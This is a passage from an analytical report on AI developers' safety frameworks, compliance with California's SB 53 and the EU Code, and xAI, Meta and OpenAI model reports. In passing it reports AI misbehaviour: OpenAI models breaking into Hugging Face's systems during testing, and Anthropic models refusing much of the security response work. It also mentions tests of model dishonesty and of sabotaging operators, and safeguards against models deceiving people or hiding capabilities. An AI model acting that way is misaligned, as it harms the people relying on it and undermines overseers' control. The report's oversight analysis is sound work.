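The August document was also xAI's current framework when the institute collected evidence for the December edition. xAI's grade therefore fell without any new xAI framework for reviewers to assess. Several other things had changed:

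- Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined.
- xAI had answered the survey for the December edition but did not answer the one for 2026.
- The new sheets quoted SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws for context, so reviewers could compare xAI's August text with requirements that California enacted a month after xAI wrote it.

A one-step change in grade can also reflect a very small change in score. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the main table, though it still appears as a C+ in one place in the text of the index. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one lowered a company by a full letter, the average would fall by 1/7, or about 0.14 points. Two such changes would lower it by 0.29, nearly the width of a step.

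The reviewers also did not have OpenAI's compliance text, which OpenAI published six days before the cut-off. For Anthropic, they had both the voluntary policy and the compliance framework.

Meta is the only late adopter whose grades allow a comparison before and after SB 53 took effect. Its grade rose from D+ to C- after it introduced a new framework with several additions that match the Act, so the law may have contributed. But Meta also answered the institute's survey in 2026, unlike for the previous edition, and the survey includes questions about safety practices and frameworks. Without the individual grades, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new framework.

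#### How xAI's newer versions might score

xAI's December 2025 framework would probably score slightly higher than its August version on SaferAI's criteria. In August, xAI wrote only that it had appropriate information security standards, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% for protecting model weights. In December, xAI addressed that gap by adding encryption, access controls and monitoring for SB 53, and it kept nearly everything else the same.

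The June 2026 version could score higher or lower than the one the study rated. It has more on security, but xAI removed its list of critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, which the study had called the leading practice in the industry for publishing risk models. xAI also dropped the passage on reporting breaches anonymously, which the study had given 75% for encouraging staff to speak up.

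### Agreement between the two exercises

Five companies appear in both the SaferAI study and the Summer 2026 index. The two rank them in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places.

This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence to prepare its sheets. The reviewers did their own grading, so their agreement suggests that different people read the documents in similar ways, but it does not show that SaferAI chose the right criteria.

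The December 2025 edition is a closer comparison because its reviewers graded frameworks from roughly the same period as the study's. They gave Google DeepMind the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI, while Stelling and colleagues placed it 13 points below OpenAI and one point below Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments, since other raters also consider safety research and reports on individual models. This explanation fits the index's overall grades better than its framework grades, which are supposed to concern the frameworks alone. The framework grades may differ more because reviewers were free to choose their own weights.

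The two exercises also differ on what xAI's framework contains. According to the study, no company sets a measurable limit for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. But xAI's August 2025 limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions was one, and the institute's sheet correctly lists it as a quantitative threshold. The omission has little effect on xAI's total. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 0% to 50% would add less than one point.

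### Sensitivity to length and weights

The SaferAI scale rewards detail, which gives longer documents an advantage. Amazon's high score for security is based on nearly three pages of description, including the encryption standards it uses. A company with equally good security that wrote only one sentence about it would score close to zero. This is a reasonable way to judge a company's public promises, but it can make a company with a brief framework look poorly protected.

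A longer framework is not necessarily stricter, either. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good enough. A company could earn credit for defining a clear threshold even if a model would become dangerous well before reaching it. It could also earn credit for promising an outside audit, then choose an auditor with little expertise.

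Changing the weights affects individual companies' results more than the group averages. Without governance, for example, Meta and Google DeepMind tie at 23%, and G42 drops from third place to fifth. Early adopters average 28% and late adopters 16%, the same 12-point gap as before. The early adopters' lead therefore does not depend on how much governance counts, but small differences between companies mean very little.

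### The raters' own positions

G42 came third in SaferAI's study, which discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The benchmark is also based on an approach to risk management that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, helped develop, so a company that took SaferAI's advice would probably do well. Excluding G42 lowers the late adopters' average only from 17% to 16%.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blames a lack of regulation for a race in which competition outweighs safety (Fortune, 2025). One of the institute's reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but people who favour binding rules may grade voluntary documents harshly. That could lower every company's grade, though it would not obviously favour early adopters over late ones.

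Companies can gain credit in the index's overall grades for completing the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither counts toward the framework grade, so that grade is more useful for comparing documents. Mistral, one of the lowest-rated companies, has objected that the index does not suit its approach, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

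### Good documents and good practice

A framework score cannot show whether a company follows its framework. A company may ignore an impressive framework, or have careful internal procedures but publish little about them. Ratings of practice are a useful check, although they also rely largely on what companies disclose.

The risk assessment domain of the Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on the tests they have carried out, not on their promises. In 2026, all three early adopters received a C+, while Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. The early adopters' grade is 1.3 points above the average for Meta and xAI, compared with a gap of about 1.0 for frameworks.

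AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that rates companies' safety work, gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17% in July 2025, compared with 5% for Meta and 3% each for Microsoft and xAI. Its ratings cover risk assessment, safety research and preparation to prevent theft of model weights, among other things. The three early adopters' average score was about six times that of the three late adopters. In SaferAI's study of frameworks, it was only about 1.6 times as high for the same companies.

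The percentages are on different scales, and AI Lab Watch published its scores before xAI finished its first framework. Still, both comparisons suggest that late adopters' documents came closer to those of early adopters than their practices did. One would expect this if writing a framework takes less work than building the teams and tests it describes.

### Ratings since June 2026

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published new frameworks by then, so the update may be the first rating to include their compliance texts. The institute had not released a newer index of its own by early December, when its home page still listed the Summer edition.

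Other recent ratings test models instead of documents. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI found that safeguards held on an Anthropic and an OpenAI model but failed on an xAI and a Google model (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). On December 2, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) described a tracker that compares how models behave as autonomous agents. Models whose weights anyone can download did worst in that comparison.

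## Which developers still publish no framework

No developer is known to have published its first safety framework because of a law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published the new frameworks of 2026, and all five had published an earlier one before SB 53 took effect.

The latest evidence on the remaining developers is from December 2026 for Mistral, June 2026 for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and December 2025 for most of the others.

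### The count since December 2025

In December 2025, METR knew of twelve developers that had published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute then checked nine companies, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Five were among METR's twelve, and the other four (Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) still had no public framework.

The institute can miss documents, as it did with xAI's December 2025 framework, so a blank on its sheets doesn't prove that a developer has published no framework. The evidence is strongest for Z.ai, which answered the institute's survey and could have pointed to a framework if it had one. Later searches for Mistral by name, on December 6, 2026, found no public framework.

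METR's December 2025 count is the latest evidence for the companies that the institute did not check. It did not include the large Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot. It also did not include Apple or the younger American companies Cursor, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI. Any of them could have published a framework since then. The available evidence therefore shows no developer that published its first framework because of a mandate, but it could have missed some.

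xAI is the closest case of a legal duty prompting a developer to publish its first framework. It finished its framework 18 days after the EU's duties began in August 2025, but it had already published a draft and was overdue on its Seoul promise. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance texts, but both had already published frameworks. In South Korea, Naver published its framework in 2024, before the country's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

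The American laws would be expected to produce few first frameworks because of how they are designed. SB 53 can produce one only if a company exceeds both the compute and revenue limits, has no framework already, and is under California's jurisdiction. Most companies that clearly exceed both limits signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks in 2025 or earlier.

### Why the others have published nothing

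The table lists the most likely reason each company has not published a framework. Few of these companies disclose how much compute they use, so the reasons are partly inferred.

| Developer | Latest evidence of no framework | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | December 2026 | Probably above the EU compute limit and below the American one; EU rules may not require it to publish |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Revenue far above SB 53's limit; compute unclear; California's reach untested |
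| DeepSeek | June 2026 | V3 was below both compute limits; revenue not public; California's reach untested |
| Z.ai | June 2026 | May be below the revenue limit; California's reach untested |
| ByteDance, Tencent | December 2025 | Same as Alibaba |
| MiniMax, Moonshot, 01.AI | December 2025 | Same as Z.ai |
| IBM, Samsung | December 2025 (related documents only) | Revenue far above the limit; compute probably below it |
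| Apple | December 2025 | Revenue far above the limit; compute unclear |
| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | December 2025 | Probably below the American compute limit |
| Cursor, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | December 2025 | Compute and revenue unclear |

As IBM's case shows, signing the EU Code does not necessarily lead to a framework. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists IBM among the American signatories, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the Code's safety commitments apply only to systemic-risk models, so a signatory without such a model does not need a framework to meet them.

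The same article lists Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha as European signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. Six of those nine companies were already on METR's list, so the Code could have led at most three of them (IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha) to publish a framework for the first time.

The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* said in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to identify the most advanced ones.

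### Mistral's position

The French company Mistral is the clearest case of a developer that made public promises but has not published a framework. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and later the EU Code. In October 2026 it released Mistral Large 4, its most capable model so far.

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on October 6. The model has 1 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. The company trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. It released the weights on October 29, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that the training cluster draws 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

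#### Which compute limits Large 4 crosses

Mistral's announcements of the model do not give its total training compute. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, Mistral would have needed about 34 trillion tokens to reach the EU limit and about 340 trillion to reach SB 53's. Some developers had reported training on more than 30 trillion tokens by 2025, so the first figure is realistic but the second is not.

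The number of chips gives a rough check. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the cluster's daily total would be:

3,800 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23

At that rate, Mistral would cross the EU limit after about 30 days and the American limit after about 300. Training at lower precision could halve both times. Reinforcement learning would lengthen them, because it usually uses the chips less efficiently.

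Both estimates suggest that Large 4 is above the EU's threshold and below the one in California's SB 53. If so, SB 53 does not require Mistral to have a framework, whatever its revenue, unless the company has trained, or started training, a much larger model. The EU's rules apply unless Mistral has successfully contested the presumption that its model poses systemic risk.

Mistral would also be among the companies most affected by a change to the EU limit. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said the chairs had publicly suggested raising the limit to 10^26 operations. On the estimates above, Large 4 would then no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, although the AI Office could still designate it.

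#### What Mistral has published instead

Mistral does publish some safety information. For the October 29 release, it reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests on the cyber-related parts of three public tests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Before releasing the weights, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities access to a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities to look for problems.

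These results cover one model. A framework would have set out beforehand the level of ability at which Mistral would withhold the weights. Such a rule matters more for open-weight models, because users can retrain a downloaded model until it no longer refuses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's 2026 framework requires open-weight releases to have safeguards that hold up against realistic attackers, including those who continue training the model.

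A threshold would also be easy to justify for cybersecurity. Mistral describes Large 4 as one of the strongest models in the world for cybersecurity and reports that it solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. Mistral argues that defenders need a model that will reproduce real software flaws, since several closed models refuse to do so. That is a reasonable case for releasing the model, but a reader can't tell from it how much stronger the next model could be before Mistral would decide differently.

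### What the EU Code keeps private

Mistral may have a framework that it has not published. Under the Code, the full document goes to the AI Office, and the public may receive nothing.

| Information | What the AI Office receives | What signatories must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full, unredacted text within five business days of internal approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
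| Updates | Full text on the same deadline, with a changelog giving reasons | An updated summary, on the same condition |
| Report on a model | A report prepared before release, with a detailed justification for accepting the risks | A summary, on the same condition |
| Details of tests, and records of key decisions | On request | Nothing |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

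The condition in the last column comes from Measure 10.2. Signatories publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, but in practice the company decides first and the AI Office can disagree.

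A signatory is also exempt from publishing a summary of its framework if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than models already judged acceptable. Campos gives the example of a company that releases three sizes of a model at once. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the smaller ones similar protections, it has little more to do for them.

Mistral would have difficulty claiming the exemption by comparing Large 4 with its earlier models, since it calls Large 4 its most capable model to date. It could instead argue that a public summary would not help anyone reduce the risk, but that argument is weaker for an open model than for a closed one. Once the weights are public, the companies that run the model control many of the remaining safeguards, so they can use information about which dangers Mistral tested for and what it found.

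#### When the AI Office should have received a framework

A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts a systemic-risk model on the market, and no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that it has such a model. If Large 4 is Mistral's first systemic-risk model and the public preview counts as putting it on the market, Mistral had to approve a framework by September 22, 2026 at the latest, and the AI Office should have had the text by September 29. If only the release of the weights counts, the dates are October 15 and October 22.

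Mistral's lack of a published framework has three possible explanations. Mistral may have sent the AI Office a framework and decided that a public summary was unnecessary. It may believe that it has no systemic-risk model and so is not required to have a framework. Or it may have missed the deadline. No public information shows which explanation is correct.

The Commission can find out which developers still publish no framework, because it can now demand documents from them. But in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access alone is not enough, because developers still choose for themselves what "safe" means and when a test is conclusive, and do not have to disclose these as choices. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

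Martino Lena's concern applies more strongly to a private framework. When xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, anyone could compare the two versions and criticise the change. If Mistral did the same in a document that only the AI Office holds, no outsider would know.

Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework, so a private one would not fulfill that promise. Mistral can therefore comply fully with the EU Code and still be almost two years late in publishing one.

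In his August 2025 talk, Campos predicted that companies would have to give the AI Office estimates of how likely a disaster is, but would leave them out of the public summaries, at least in the short term, because they would look bad. He also hoped that the Code would raise standards at "the companies that are really not doing much", with significant effects by mid-2026. By then, the public could see no such effect at Mistral.

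### Chinese developers' pledges and standards

Of the four developers in the Future of Life Institute's index that publish no framework, three are Chinese. They have signed industry pledges and work under Chinese rules, but neither the pledges nor the rules have led them to publish one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the main documents.

| Date | Document | Status | Content |
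|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding | Registration and a security assessment before public release |
| December 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments | Voluntary; 17 companies | Testing before release and throughout a model's life |
| April 2025 | Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended | Technical requirements covering 31 kinds of risk |
| July 2025 | Updated Commitments | Voluntary; five new signatories | Adds assessment of misuse "in frontier fields" |
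| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Model for developers to adopt | Warning levels and red lines for severe risks |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework, updated | Guidance | Names weapons and loss of human control as risks |

Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek were among the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. The signatories promised to assess safety before release, red-team their models (deliberately try to make them misbehave) and have ways of dealing with security flaws.

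The Future of Life Institute lists the July 2025 version in place of a framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to explain clearly how they identify and reduce risks. They also promise safeguards for open-source projects and protection against data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to change how a model behaves.

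A company that wrote down its own baselines and procedures under these commitments would have much of a safety framework. But the commitments are the same for every signatory, so they don't specify how capable a model would have to be before DeepSeek withheld it, or who at Alibaba would make that decision.

The model framework of July 2025 is much more specific. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, wrote it with the social enterprise Concordia AI. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds safeguards and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework lists public tests for measuring this risk. The framework is close to what the early adopters publish, but it does not bind a company until the company adopts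 it.

#### Binding rules for other harms

China is stricter than California in that developers of public-facing models that could influence opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release, whereas California doesn't require anyone to approve a model. But the Chinese assessment is mainly about other dangers. Developers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and are reasonably transparent and reliable, and a model that meets all these conditions could still help someone design a pathogen.

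Chinese guidance addresses such dangers. A voluntary risk management standard also includes criteria for whether an organisation has plans with assigned responsibilities and timelines and keeps monitoring its risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that followed the standard would have internal documents similar to parts of a framework, but would have no duty to publish them.

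Some Chinese developers also test for severe risks without reporting the results. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities. A Concordia AI survey cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The missing frameworks are part of this wider lack of publication and are weak evidence of how much safety work the companies do internally.

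#### A proposed Chinese mandate

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make the leading developers maintain frameworks. It bases this on China's existing emergency system, which has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A framework would fit the first two because the company would announce its thresholds and safeguards in advance, and its regular tests would serve as an early warning.

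The proposal, which is not a draft law, comes from researchers, several of them at Chinese universities. They also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause as evidence that voluntary commitments may not last. If China adopted the proposal, it could easily lead more developers to write a first framework than SB 53 does, because so many of the developers without one are Chinese. Foreigners might not be able to read these frameworks if companies only had to send them to regulators.

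### Whether SB 53 reaches Chinese developers

SB 53's compute and revenue tests do not refer to where a company is based, so a Chinese developer that met both would fit the Act's definition of a large frontier developer. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent easily exceed $500 million in revenue, so whether they fit the definition depends on their compute. Epoch AI's May 2026 list of models above 10^26 operations included none from China, but the list is probably incomplete.

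A company that fits the definition might still not be bound by the law, because courts generally presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct entirely outside the state. The attorney general would therefore have to connect the duty to something the company does in California, such as selling access to a model or offering an app to Californians. The connection would be easier to show for a company with paying customers or offices in the state than for one that trains its models in China and posts the weights online.

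Open weights also allow one company to develop a model and another to serve it to users. In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, was responding to a break-in by OpenAI models that were being tested. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. An American company can therefore use a Chinese model for sensitive work without buying anything from Z.ai. SB 53 places the framework duty on the company that trained the model, so a company that uses another developer's model would normally not need a framework for it.

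Even a successful case might achieve little, because California would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

The EU AI Act is clearer about foreign companies because it covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Open-weight developers may try to avoid the Act by telling users not to deploy a model in the EU. Campos said that Meta had attached such a notice to a download, and he expected the AI Office to reject it as a means of compliance. A Chinese developer covered by the Act could sign the Code or show compliance in another way, but neither would necessarily make a full framework public.

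New York's law expressly covers models that a company deploys or operates in the state, so a Chinese company that offers a large enough model to New Yorkers would find it harder to argue that the law does not apply. The state's public list of disclosure statements will show whether any Chinese developer has filed one.

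## Whether covered developers follow what they published

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Outsiders can check whether a report was on time by comparing its date with the model's release date. They can check whether a company follows its framework only if the framework is specific and the company publishes the relevant results.

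In 2026, Meta published safety reports for its main releases and compared its models with the risk levels in its framework. xAI published a model card for each of the three releases examined here, but one is dated six days after launch. None of the cards compares a result with a stated limit.

### xAI's model cards

The report is due at or before deployment of any new or substantially modified frontier model, according to a July 2026 guide in the National Law Review. xAI's practice had improved before this duty took effect. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune noted at the time, but the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated November 17, about six weeks before the duty began. California had already enacted SB 53 by then, so xAI may have been preparing to comply.

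The table covers three later releases. xAI has called itself SpaceXAI since July 2026, and that name is on the last two cards.

| | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | By April 7, 2026 | July 8, 2026 | August 12, 2026 |
| Date of card | April 7 | July 14 | August 12, corrected August 17 |
| xAI framework in force | December 2025 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Dishonesty on MASK | 27%, in one of two modes | 0.67%, with changed grading | 1.90%, with changed grading |
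| Dangerous biology and chemistry questions not refused | No figure | 2.1% and 3.3% | 0% and 0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, without safeguards | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Test of manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with a limit | None | "Sub-threshold", no number | Below the thresholds, no number |

#### Grok 4.20 and the two numerical limits

xAI's December 2025 framework was in force when it published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). That framework set two conditions for deployment: a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, and answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions.

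Grok 4.20's single-agent mode easily met the MASK limit on a modified version of the test. Users could also choose a multi-agent mode, in which several subagents work on a request. xAI gave no MASK result for that mode because the test replaces system prompts, which interferes with the subagents' instructions. This technical explanation is reasonable, but xAI still deployed the mode without showing that it met the limit.

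The card gives no figure for the other limit. xAI writes that its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. That description would fit a model that answered 2% of such questions, but it might also fit one that answered 8%, which would exceed the limit. The framework did not require xAI to publish the rate, so xAI did not breach it by leaving the rate out. Without the rate, however, readers cannot check whether xAI kept its own rule.

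xAI reported three of the four tests of dangerous abilities that the framework names. The missing one, BioLP-bench, asks a model to find a mistake in a biology protocol. xAI used a similar test instead, and the framework allowed it to change the list.

Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the Cybench cybersecurity challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because it was no more capable than the best existing models. The early adopters word their weapons thresholds to avoid comparisons with existing models. xAI's own framework had instead used the ability of a human professional as the standard, but the model card has no human score for Cybench.

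The card also lacks a release date, which SB 53 requires in a transparency report. xAI says only that the model was publicly available when it wrote the card, so it is unclear whether it published the card on time.

#### The late card for Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5 launched on July 8 through xAI's developer interface and coding tools, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, six days later. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) reported that the model came out without a card, but it is a weak source and dates the launch to July 9.

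If Grok 4.5 is a frontier model and xAI published nothing else that met the requirement, the company missed SB 53's deadline by six days. xAI may have posted an earlier version of the card or put the required details on another page. It has not disclosed how much computing power it used for Grok 4.5, but Epoch AI placed Grok 3 and Grok 4 above the law's computing threshold for frontier models. xAI describes Grok 4.5 as the first of a new family and its most intelligent model so far. California has taken no known public action over the date.

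Grok 4.6 came out on August 12, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The card has the same date, so xAI appears to have met the deadline for that release.

#### Thresholds without numbers

In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI writes that the model scores below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The card cites the June 2026 framework as the source of those thresholds, but the framework's public text does not define them.

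The missing threshold matters because the scores are high. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the 22.1% that xAI's 2025 draft gave for expert virologists. A high score does not prove that a model can help someone make a weapon, and xAI may have a sound reason for setting its threshold above 67.4%. But readers cannot check the company's judgment without knowing the threshold or the reason for it.

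xAI also concludes from the results that the model gives limited help to "an already-trained actor". But its June framework is concerned with models that lower the barrier for malicious people in general, which would include those with little training.

The refusal results make it less likely that xAI dropped its numerical limits because its models were failing them. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both refused more than 95% of dangerous biology and chemistry questions, so they would have met the old limit if the questions were comparable. The MASK scores were also far below 50%, but they may be lower partly because xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

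xAI's two later cards omit some of the testing in Grok 4.20's card, which included a simple game that measures manipulation and an audit of whether the model sabotages its operators. Neither later card reports a test of manipulation, though xAI made it one of its four main risks in June. For loss of control, xAI promised evaluations that include simulated deployments in controlled environments, but the later cards report nothing under that heading. Their closest results concern honesty and flattery.

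The Grok 4.6 card is better in other ways. Unnamed outside evaluators tested the model's cyber abilities without the usual restrictions, and xAI reports that they reached the same conclusions as its own staff. Five days after the release, xAI corrected four sets of results, including those on MASK, and listed the corrections in a changelog, something its June framework lacks.

### Meta's safety reports

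Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and announced its new framework and the model's safety report the same day. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta assesses all three risks in its framework (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) and judges the remaining risk acceptable for using the model in its Meta AI assistant.

Some outside evidence suggests that Meta tested the model before release. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes how Meta used PropensityBench, a set of simulated high-stakes situations that the university developed with Scale AI. The university was publicising its own research, and its account does not show that Meta's conclusions were right.

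Meta wrote a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents on one problem. It repeated the tests for all three risks and reported that the risk levels stayed the same. xAI had a similar choice with Grok 4.20 but reported the model's dangerous capabilities only in single-agent mode.

The framework had a more visible effect in July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, found that the model reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta reports that it then built and tested safeguards that reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", as its framework requires before deployment, and therefore released the model.

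This is the clearest example of a late adopter's threshold leading to a specific response. Meta set the threshold, ran the assessment and decided that the safeguards were good enough, so the report is the company's own account of following its procedure. An independent reviewer might have reached a different result.

SB 53 may not have required all these reports. According to Fortune (2026), Meta says its new methods can match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick model with less than a tenth of the computing power. Meta also describes Muse Spark as the first step towards larger models. Muse Spark could therefore have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the Act did not require Meta to publish the first report.

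### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public complaint that a company had broken its framework under SB 53 concerned OpenAI, an early adopter. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. That rating meant OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough to help cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

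The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories a year earlier, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that these safeguards are meant to stop a highly capable model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

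OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

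Two separate issues are in dispute:

- **The meaning of the framework.** If High cyber capability is enough to trigger the safeguards, OpenAI probably broke its promise, since its defence was that it did not need them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.
- **The model's autonomy.** Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model could work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule it out, because an earlier and less advanced model already led public tests of autonomous work.

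OpenAI's defence is weaker on autonomy. It has treated other models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, but it did not apply the same caution here.

OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by changing the sentence before the release, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a plan that it chooses itself and can change when necessary, and to be honest about that plan.

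The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty, lawsuit or public finding on the complaint is known, so it is still unclear how a court would treat an ambiguous promise. SB 53's good-faith exemption applies to the ban on false statements, but it does not clearly excuse a company that fails to follow its framework because it misread it.

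OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance text in February, so the Preparedness Framework was the obvious document to hold it to. The May 2026 compliance text does not tie any particular safeguard to its tiers, so a similar complaint would now have to rely on its references to the Preparedness Framework.

### Specific and vague promises

The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had linked a named level of risk to particular safeguards. A late adopter could conclude that the safest framework for the company is one that makes no such link. The table shows what it would take to prove that a company had broken each kind of promise.

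| Promise | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: extra safeguards for certain High-risk models | A release of such a model without them |
| Meta, April 2026: no deployment until the risk is "moderate or lower" | A release that Meta's own assessment still rated as high-risk |
| xAI, December 2025: answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | A result of 5% or more on xAI's test |
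| xAI, June 2026: a full risk assessment at least once a year | No assessment within a year |
| xAI, June 2026: "will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | Proof that xAI had judged the risks unacceptable and went ahead |
| xAI, June 2026: "may utilize" public and internal benchmarks | None |

xAI says it "may utilize" benchmarks, so it would not break that commitment if it never ran one. The phrase "will only proceed" sounds much firmer, but xAI decides which risks are acceptable and has not published its criteria.

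Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the companies' frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because some lack numerical thresholds and do not make clear who decides. That criticism also covers early adopters.

Vague wording does not protect a company completely. The attorney general can demand internal documents, which might contain limits that the public framework omits. A company must also be careful about what it says elsewhere. xAI stated in the Grok 4.6 card that its framework defines thresholds, so a regulator could ask what they are. If none exist, the statement might be misleading under SB 53. If they appear in a confidential version for the EU's AI Office, xAI would have a good answer, but it would still have to explain why the public framework leaves them out.

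The complaint's influence on other companies is also uncertain. xAI removed its limits less than five months later, but nothing public connects the two events. In April, two months after the complaint, Meta instead added numerical tests and firmer conditions for deployment.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No late adopter is known to have been penalized under SB 53 or the EU AI Act. California's best-known action against one of them in 2026 concerned other laws. On January 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) refers to criminal law and to California's civil laws. Such images do serious harm but fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so a company could follow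 its framework and still produce them.

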